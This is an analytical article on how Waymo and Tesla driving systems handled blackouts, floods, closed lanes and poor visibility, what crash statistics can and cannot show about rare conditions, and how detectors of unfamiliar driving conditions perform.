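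Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. That is somewhat reassuring, but 11 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 independent entries would have about a 5% chance of producing none. The three cars on 9 November may have entered the same closure, which would weaken the evidence further because their entries would not be independent. The outcome also depends on where workers are standing, which could differ the next time a car enters.

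## A citywide blackout, flooded roads and poor visibility

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes a few at a time, but the blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected many at once. Hundreds were driving when the traffic lights went out across much of the city, and many stopped in the road, waiting for a person to respond to a query.

### The evening of the blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent that it may go, and it waits at the intersection until the agent answers.

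Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the outage area. Waymo detected dark signals as early as noon but says its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park cars or call them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

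In the filing, Waymo reports 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition, meaning that a car stopped for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances, according to a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The 1,593 stops involved 829 cars, an average of nearly two stops each, although the SFCTA summary refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and that only an expert review of each one could show whether the car needed help.

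The stopped cars also delayed public transport and emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the way to the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well within the hours that Waymo describes as free of notable trouble, and firefighters had to move it before more engines could get through.

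The company's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A similar but smaller problem had occurred on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

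SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Staff recorded incidents only when they had time, so the count is probably too low. SFMTA also says that most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to driverless cars.

### Why the requests piled up

The cars could mostly handle the intersections. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made at least 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings without a two-minute wait. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

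A simple queueing example shows how a fleet can work well for months and then stall within an hour. Suppose 800 cars each request remote assistance once every four hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. The fleet sends 200 requests an hour, and ten agents can answer 600. If the cars send requests independently, the hourly number has a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 200. An hour with 600 requests would be 28 standard deviations above the average, so ten agents look like more than enough.

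A blackout now makes each car send one extra request an hour. The cars would send 1,000 requests an hour if they all kept moving, which is 400 more than the agents can answer. The queue does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. It levels off when the cars still moving send requests exactly as fast as the agents answer them. If M is the number of moving cars, then

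M × 1.25 = 600

so M is 480. The other 320 cars are standing still, and each waits 320/600 of an hour, or 32 minutes.

| Situation | Requests per hour if all cars move | Requests the agents can answer per hour | Cars standing still at once | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 600 | about 3 | 1 minute |
| Blackout | 1,000 | 600 | 320 | 32 minutes |
| Blackout, twice as many agents | 1,000 | 1,200 | about 18 | just over 1 minute |
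| Blackout, cars ask a quarter as often about dark signals | 400 | 600 | about 7 | just over 1 minute |

These numbers are invented. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot calculate the real ones. The example shows why a small change in demand or staffing can matter so much. Requests rise fivefold in the blackout, but the number of stationary cars rises about a hundredfold because demand exceeds the agents' capacity.

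A real queue can be worse than this one because the cars share streets. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others.

If car A is stopped in front of car B, answering B's request first doesn't help. Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can add to delays from understaffing.

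Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of mobile phone service had cut the cars off from their remote staff. Waymo later said that requests had arrived faster than agents could answer them, which makes lost connections less likely as the main cause but does not rule out that some cars also lost contact.

The cars' own software was partly at fault, since a competent human driver can cross at a dark signal without asking anyone for confirmation. Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. A single dark signal was therefore a familiar situation that the cars could handle. Having so many cars meet dark signals at once was unfamiliar, and testing one car at one intersection would not have revealed the problem.

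### Waymo's changes and the earthquake argument

Waymo told the CPUC in January 2026 that it had made two technical changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests (see the last row of the table). A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so that the company can act sooner. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and described further measures, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

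Critics think an earthquake would be a much harder test. Koopman said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that if a company responds poorly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She also rejected the idea that the blackout was an edge case, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time."

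The strength of this argument depends on how well Waymo's repairs for one emergency would work in another. Marking a blackout region helps cars deal with dark signals, but not with rubble, a cracked road or a fire hose across the street. An earthquake could also disable the mobile network. Adding agents would then be useless, since no request could reach them, and the company might also be unable to send the cars the blackout marking. On the other hand, nobody has shown that the cars would behave in an earthquake as they did that evening, and human drivers would get stuck too.

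A level 4 automated driving system must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without relying on a person to take over, while a level 3 system may hand the task to a person. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He has pushed for the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

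San Francisco wants state regulators to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with joint exercises to test them and stricter requirements for larger fleets. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long, which Waymo mostly treats as confidential. Waymo opposes new rules on this point and told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking should address.

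In July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). According to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026), California will introduce fines from 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles.

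### Slowing for a flood without stopping

Unlike the cars that waited unnecessarily during the blackout, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, kept going when it should have stopped. On 20 April 2026, it came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later (WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026)). WPXI also reports that another empty Waymo car had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April.

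Slowing down for a puddle is reasonable, but the water hides the road beneath it, so a car may detect that a lane is wet but not whether the water is 5 or 50 centimetres deep. A lower speed reduces the force of hitting shallow water, but it does not stop deep water from lifting the car or pushing it sideways. If the depth is uncertain and the car could be swept away, it should stop before the water, even if the water is probably shallow.

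On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, all capable of driverless operation. Waymo had already applied an interim remedy to every car on 20 April, the day of the flood. It used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the ODD, the conditions in which the cars may operate, to exclude more situations with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The filing does not list the new limits, but they might, for example, keep cars off a low-lying road when heavy rain is likely.

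This remedy makes a car less likely to encounter a flooded road, but the filing does not claim that it changes how the car responds to one. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), notes that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and requires the company to describe it in an amended report.

The weakness of the interim remedy became clear on 20 May, when more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. One Waymo car needed recovery, and the storm held up "a handful" of others. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. The company said such alerts were only one of its inputs, but the others evidently did not keep the cars away from the water either.

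Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in one of the cars. Her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. It first pulled over into a flooded church parking lot, then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the right lane, which had more water, although other cars were getting through on the left. Knudsen said an agent had to reverse the car out of the water at the first and third stops.

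Her account suggests a different fault from the one in the recall. In San Antonio the car detected the water and slowed down, whereas a car that enters a flood at normal speed has probably either missed the water or judged it harmless. The third stop also shows how useful other traffic can be for judging depth. A lane that cars are driving through is probably shallow enough, and a human driver would normally follow them. But this is one passenger's account, and Waymo has not published the car's logs.

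Weather limits also cannot help when a flood has another cause, such as a burst water main. The newspaper asked Waymo how its cars would respond to one, and the company did not answer.

### Pausing the service

Waymo has often responded to flood risk by taking its whole fleet off the road. It did so in the Bay Area on 25 December 2025, when the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning (Futurism's *Christmas Break*). In May 2026 it halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio had been without service since late April (Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Service in Atlanta resumed the following week (a second Atlanta Journal-Constitution article, 2026).

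Suspending service works only if it happens early enough. On 18 November 2026, a storm brought 2.31 inches of rain to downtown San Francisco, nearly as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but it did not suspend service until after 11 a.m. (Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026)). By the mayor's count, at least five cars were stranded on flooded streets. A passenger in one of them waited half an hour before remote staff got the car into the right lane.

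Some of these cars made the opposite mistake from the one in San Antonio. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. The car stayed out of danger but blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Stopping is much better for a passenger than being swept into a creek, but for an ambulance behind the car it may be no better than what happened in the blackout.

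Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through water, and nothing published shows which. Waymo may have made its cars stop for water, and this may have caused the new problem. But water can also disable a car, as apparently happened on Bayshore Boulevard. These causes would need different repairs.

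Waymo acted earlier before the next storms, suspending Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November after several days of talks with the city. It gave no date for the service's return (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026)). A suspension avoids stranded cars almost completely, but it leaves everyone without the service when walking and cycling are least attractive. In this case, the mayor was already asking people to avoid unnecessary travel.

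### Glare, fog and dust

The car's sensors detected the hazard in the San Antonio flood, but sun glare, fog and dust can prevent a car from detecting a hazard at all. NHTSA has been investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving since October 2024. It opened the case after four reported crashes in which the system was in use and visibility was poor. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

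Despite its name, the system in these cars is supervised driver assistance, not an ADS. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this level 2. A Waymo car has nobody supervising from the driver's seat. In its January filing to the CPUC, Waymo argued that companies offering rides with level 2 systems should not be allowed to market them as "self-driving". The distinction is real, though Waymo competes with Tesla and would benefit from such a rule.

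NHTSA wants to know whether the system can recognise that its view has deteriorated and respond properly. This differs from recognising pedestrians or cars, because the system may detect nothing whether the road is clear or the camera is blinded. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead in one of every 1,000 moments, and the cameras detect 99% of pedestrians in clear air but only 40% in glare. When the system detects nobody, the chance that somebody is there is about 1 in 100,000 in clear air and about 60 times higher, or 1 in 1,700, in glare. Software that doesn't detect the glare will keep driving as if the chance were 1 in 100,000.

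In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to about 3.2 million. An engineering analysis is a more detailed technical stage that can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding that the system is defective. The agency was concerned that Tesla's software had failed to recognise impaired camera views or had warned drivers only just before a crash.

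These crashes are harder to interpret than the Waymo cases because a driver was supposed to be supervising. An attentive driver might have prevented some of them, so a crash alone does not show that the software was unfit for supervised use. But the driver is a poor safeguard if the warning comes too late, and fog or dust can blind the driver as well as the cameras.

### One car or the whole fleet

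The cases differ in what the software noticed, in what the cars then did, and in whether many cars failed together.

| Case | Did the software detect the condition? | Was the response right? | Did many cars fail together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout | Mostly yes | Usually, but some cars waited in intersections | Yes, through a shared queue |
| San Antonio flood, 20 April | Yes | No, the car slowed but did not stop | No |
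| Atlanta flood, 20 May | Apparently not always | No, cars drove into water | A handful, in one storm |
| San Francisco flood, 18 November | Apparently yes on Oak Street | The Oak Street car avoided the water but blocked a lane | At least five, in one storm |
| Tesla crashes in poor visibility | Under investigation | No, though drivers were also responsible | No, the crashes were separate |

Better detection would have helped little in San Antonio, where the car had already detected the water, but it might have kept Knudsen's car out of the second flood. In the blackout, the most useful improvements were fewer requests and more capacity to answer them.

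Tesla's drivers and Waymo's remote staff are both human fallbacks, but they fail in different ways. Every Tesla has its own driver, so a thousand Teslas in fog have a thousand people to take over, though some may be inattentive. A thousand Waymo cars share a much smaller remote staff, which is more efficient on ordinary days but can be overloaded when all the cars need help at once.

An average failure rate, such as the number of stuck cars per day or per million miles, doesn't show this difference. Suppose each of 800 cars is stuck 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight are stuck at any moment, and the number almost never reaches 20. If a shared cause instead leaves all 800 cars stationary on a city's streets at the same time, 1% of the time, the average is still eight.

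A planned suspension also leaves all riders without service at once, though it is far safer than an unplanned failure. Smith and the legal scholar Matthew Wansley have called for emergency planning that accounts for mass dependence on automated vehicles. If many residents gave up their own cars, a fleet that withdrew before every major storm could leave them without transport during an evacuation.

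## What the crash record shows about rare conditions

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that failures like these have done little harm so far. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

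| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the benchmark rates, human drivers covering the same distance would have been in 841 more injury crashes than Waymo. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 at the benchmark rate. The gap is narrowest for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo had 88, compared with 169 at the benchmark rate.

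### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It divides crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, by miles driven, because the mileage total includes both cars when two human drivers collide. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each crash once would make the human rate look little more than half its actual value.

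Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark in two ways. It raises the injury crash rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often dense districts with more crashes.

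The mileage estimates are annual averages, so they don't show how much people drive at different times of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, estimates this using traffic data from the company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, human crash rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the overall average. A journal has accepted the study after peer review, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

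Robotaxis drive a larger share of their miles late at night and in dense areas than human drivers do. Humans driving in the same mix of places and times would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average human driver. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles. Their rate was significantly lower in every period of the day and week the researchers examined, so night driving as a whole does not seem to be a hidden weakness.

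### Independent checks and objections

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, preprint, *Rise of the machines*) read the companies' descriptions of their crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 64 Waymo crashes met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The method needs no correction for unreported human crashes, but the judgements are subjective and the mileage comes from Waymo.

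Both analyses find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they don't always agree on how much less. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues implies 76%. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS rate is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of the gap between them. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS rate covers the whole urbanized area and Waymo's gives more weight to the districts its cars use.

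Empty cars also lower the injury rate because they have nobody inside to be hurt, and nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the share of crashes that injured someone in driverless and human-driven vehicles and found that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. This answers the objection well for crash frequency, but not for the injury figures.

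Others object to using human drivers as the benchmark. Streetsblog NYC (2026) calls them far too low a bar, and critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) note that the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. The age of the cars appears to matter little. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models. Distraction and drunkenness are harder to remove from the benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Teoh and colleagues think robotaxis can legitimately be compared with either how people drive or how well they could drive.

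### How a good average can hide a rare weakness

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the Waymo fleet's miles are in flooded lanes, and that its cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human driver's overall rate. In 271.3 million miles, the fleet would drive about 27,000 miles in flooded lanes and have about ten injury crashes there. Adding ten crashes to Waymo's total of about 182 would raise its overall rate from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles and reduce its advantage over human drivers from 82% to 81%.

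A record of no crashes in the rare condition would still prove little. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm), which is 5% when rm is about 3. Zero crashes in m miles therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Waymo had driven about 170 million miles by the end of 2025. A condition present in one mile in 10,000 would account for about 17,000 of those miles. Zero crashes in that distance would rule out only rates above 3 per 17,000 miles, or 176 per million, which is 47 times the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The miles driven since then have lowered this limit, but not enough to change the conclusion. The table uses the June 2026 total.

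| Share of miles in the condition | Miles driven in it | Highest crash rate that zero crashes leave possible, per million miles | Multiple of the average human injury-crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 million | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 271,000 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27,100 | 111 | 29 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,710 | 1,106 | 293 |

The record can thus show that Waymo's cars do better than the average human driver in a condition that makes up 1% of their miles, but not in one that makes up 0.01%. For the rarer condition, the fleet would have to drive about 800,000 miles in it without an injury crash, and so about 8 billion miles in total. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take nearly 40 more years to reach 8 billion.

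These figures are limits on what can be proved from the data, not estimates of the risk. They are also unfair to the cars, because people crash more often in floods and fog too. A fair comparison would use the human crash rate in the same condition. But cars with the same software tend to fail together, so many miles in a single storm are weaker evidence than the same distance spread over many storms.

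Waymo's 182 injury crashes include any that happened in rare conditions on surface streets, so the average limits how much harm those conditions can have caused so far. But this is reassuring only while the conditions stay rare, and Waymo notes that its data include no appreciable snowfall.

### Failures that never become crashes

Many of the failures behind Waymo's recalls add nothing to its injury rates. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses hit nobody. The comparison would have excluded even a collision in one of those lanes, because Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to include them. The car that delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout would not count either, even if the delay harmed a patient.

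Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped robotaxi. But to match police records, they exclude crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist. Koopman, the safety expert who criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout, told Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

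The public record of such failures depends heavily on how they are reported. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report a crash if automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. The order originally covered any physical contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA set minimum thresholds for property damage, so a later fall in reports is not in itself evidence of safer driving. A rise in crashes can also be misleading. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

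The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves and leave things out. Jang had a language model judge from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For 512 crashes, a separate field on the form named a police agency. In 46% of these, the description did not mention the police and the model judged the crash too minor to report. Researchers who rely on the descriptions will therefore miss some important crashes.

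A recall can reveal a rare fault before it injures anyone, as the flood recall did, but only if someone notices a pattern and the company or NHTSA treats it as a safety defect. A company that monitors its cars closely may file more recalls than a careless competitor. Traffic citations require a police officer or a camera, and without the cameras on Austin's school buses, Waymo's illegal passes there might have gone unnoticed. None of these records shows how often the cars handled the same situation correctly.

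### Old miles and new software

Waymo calculates most of its published rates from all its driverless miles, across software versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers have long pooled different versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. The first half of 2026 alone accounts for 37% of the total. But a faulty release may be on the road for only a few weeks. If such a release doubled the injury-crash rate for 10 million miles, it would cause about seven extra crashes and raise the pooled rate from 0.67 to 0.69, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

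Dividing the miles into smaller groups leaves too few crashes in each to estimate a rate reliably. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes, so the true rate could be between about one-eighth and almost four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

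Pooling crash data works best when the software and the roads stay similar, and Waymo has changed both. A low crash rate on surface streets in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safe a new release will be on freeways in Miami, where speeds are higher and the hazards are different.

### Linking crashes to conditions

Crash reports often record whether the road was wet or dark, but no public source gives the number of miles Waymo's cars drove in those conditions. Two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, or 3%, happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. If the fleet drove 3% of its miles on wet roads, it crashed about as often there as on dry ones. If it drove only 0.5% of its miles on wet roads, perhaps because Waymo suspends service in storms, its crash rate there was more than six times its rate on dry roads. In the same study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in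 the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers', but robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

The clearest published sign of a weakness in particular conditions comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. According to Jang's summary, crashes of the automated vehicles were less likely in most matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent in turns. Because the study compares crashes with other crashes rather than with miles driven, and mixes driverless cars with cars that a person was supervising, it can't show that a Waymo car is more dangerous at dusk.

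IIHS president David Harkey said that the current data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data for these comparisons. Teoh and colleagues want standardised mileage reports by month, location and type of operation. To study rare conditions, researchers would also need to know how often the cars encountered standing water, dark traffic lights or closed lanes, and which software release each car was running. Comparable figures for human drivers would be harder to get, because traffic data can show how many people drive at 2 a.m. but not how many encounter a flooded lane.

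For school buses, as for closed lanes, violations per encounter can provide evidence much sooner than injuries per mile. A company needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses. At 3,000 encounters a week, which is consistent with Waymo's claim of thousands, a single software release could pass this test in ten weeks.

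Near misses, such as passing within a metre of a road worker at speed, would help show which violations were dangerous. They are more common than crashes, but the number of near misses per crash may differ between ordinary and unfamiliar conditions. If a company searches its logs for hard braking, it will not find the cases in which the car never braked because it failed to detect the worker. Reviewers would have to reconstruct those encounters from the recorded sensor data, using software or people able to detect what the car missed.

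## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

A car can get through a situation missing from its training data if it detects the problem in time and has a safe response available. Researchers have tested several detection methods, and most either miss many failures or raise many false alarms.

### How a system can notice unfamiliar conditions

One method compares the judgements of several models. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several copies of an imitation planner, together called an ensemble, each on a different random resample of the same recorded drives. In a scene x, model k gives each possible plan y a likelihood q_k(y | x), which is high if the recorded driver would probably have driven that way. The models tend to agree in familiar scenes, where the recordings constrain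 all of them, and to disagree elsewhere. The variance across the models measures their disagreement about a plan:

u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

The planner, called robust imitative planning, then chooses the plan whose lowest rating is highest:

y\* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

The full method adds a bonus for plans that end near the car's next goal. Suppose three models rate three plans at an unfamiliar junction, with these invented log-likelihoods:

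| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −8 | −9 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Continue at full speed | −9 | −1 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Slow down in lane | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 0.2 |

A planner that used only model 1 would swerve, and one that used only model 2 would continue at full speed. The worst-case rule selects slowing down, which no model scores poorly. If the selected plan's variance is still above a threshold τ, the car asks a human driver for help or switches to a safe default. Filos and colleagues set τ so that the check misses only a chosen share of failures. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well the variance separates good plans from bad ones.

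An ensemble planner was trained in one simulated town and tested on road shapes that the town lacked. It completed 87% of runs through unusual turns, compared with 74% for a similar planner with a single model. On roundabouts it still failed most runs, completing 42% compared with the single model's 20%. The variance among its models four seconds before a crash was a useful warning, but the single model's likelihood was not. A more basic weakness of an ensemble is that its models learn from the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake, such as driving into a wall with a road painted on it.

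A second method measures how far a scene lies from the training data. Engineers record a network's internal features on its training scenes, fit a probability distribution to them, and raise an alarm when a new scene's features are improbable under that distribution. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested such monitors on VAD, an end-to-end planner. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path or hit someone the human avoided. They scored each monitor by the chance that it gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success, so guessing scores 0.5.

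Distance in the front camera's features scored 0.500, and distance in the top-down features scored 0.526. A small network that used only the car's motion, driving command and planned path scored 0.900 after training on examples of failure. Some of that advantage is circular, because the planned path helps define the failure. When Advani and colleagues instead predicted whether the path would touch the road boundary, the score was 0.818. They used an ordinary validation set, so feature distance might do better on more unusual scenes. It was somewhat useful in their second test, on a network that draws lane maps, where the best distance measure scored 0.729.

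Unfamiliar conditions do not always make a driving model fail. The planner trained on city streets in Parma drove reliably on highways, where a novelty detector might have raised an alarm throughout the trip. An unusual action can also be dangerous in a familiar place. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) concludes that a detector should judge the state and the proposed action together, after a detector based on the state alone performed poorly.

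### Conformal prediction and its false alarms

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable probabilities into an alarm with a chosen miss rate, α. Engineers collect n paths that led to collisions and record the model's estimated probability that each was unsafe. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the alarm threshold. With 99 paths and a miss rate of 10%, this is the 90th probability. If it is 3%, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the model's estimate is at least 3%. A new unsafe path from the same distribution then has at least a 90% chance of causing an alarm.

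Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, applied this to two vision-language models, which take both images and text. Each model received a camera image with the planned path drawn on it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate the danger, and gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled the current scene. They tested paths from the SimLingo planner in three kinds of Fail2Drive scenario, involving hard braking, pedestrians in the lane and walls. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

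| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | False alarms on safe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos, its own answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration brings both models close to the 90% target, but a car that stopped at every alarm would stop for about half of its safe paths. Only about a quarter of the alarms were correct, even though unsafe paths made up 16% of the test frames, far more than on an ordinary drive.

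The guarantee is also weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where a car most needs it. It assumes that new unsafe paths come from the same distribution as the calibration paths, which may not be true after a distribution shift. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold even in their own experiment. Their test scenarios were separate from the calibration scenarios but of the same three kinds, so the results don't show how many unsafe paths the monitor would catch in other conditions, such as on a flooded road.

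### Explicit checks of operating limits

An explicit operational design domain (ODD) check compares measurements, forecasts and the map with limits set by engineers, such as a maximum rainfall rate, a minimum visibility or a list of permitted roads. It doesn't need to estimate how familiar the conditions are. If conditions approach a limit, the car avoids the area or ends its trip. Outsiders can inspect the rules, and engineers can replay past weather to estimate how often they would have interrupted service.

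These checks cover only conditions that somebody has listed and the system can measure. The weather limits Waymo set after the San Antonio flood did not keep its cars out of floodwater in Atlanta. A permitted road can still contain something strange, such as a mattress or a police officer walking backwards.

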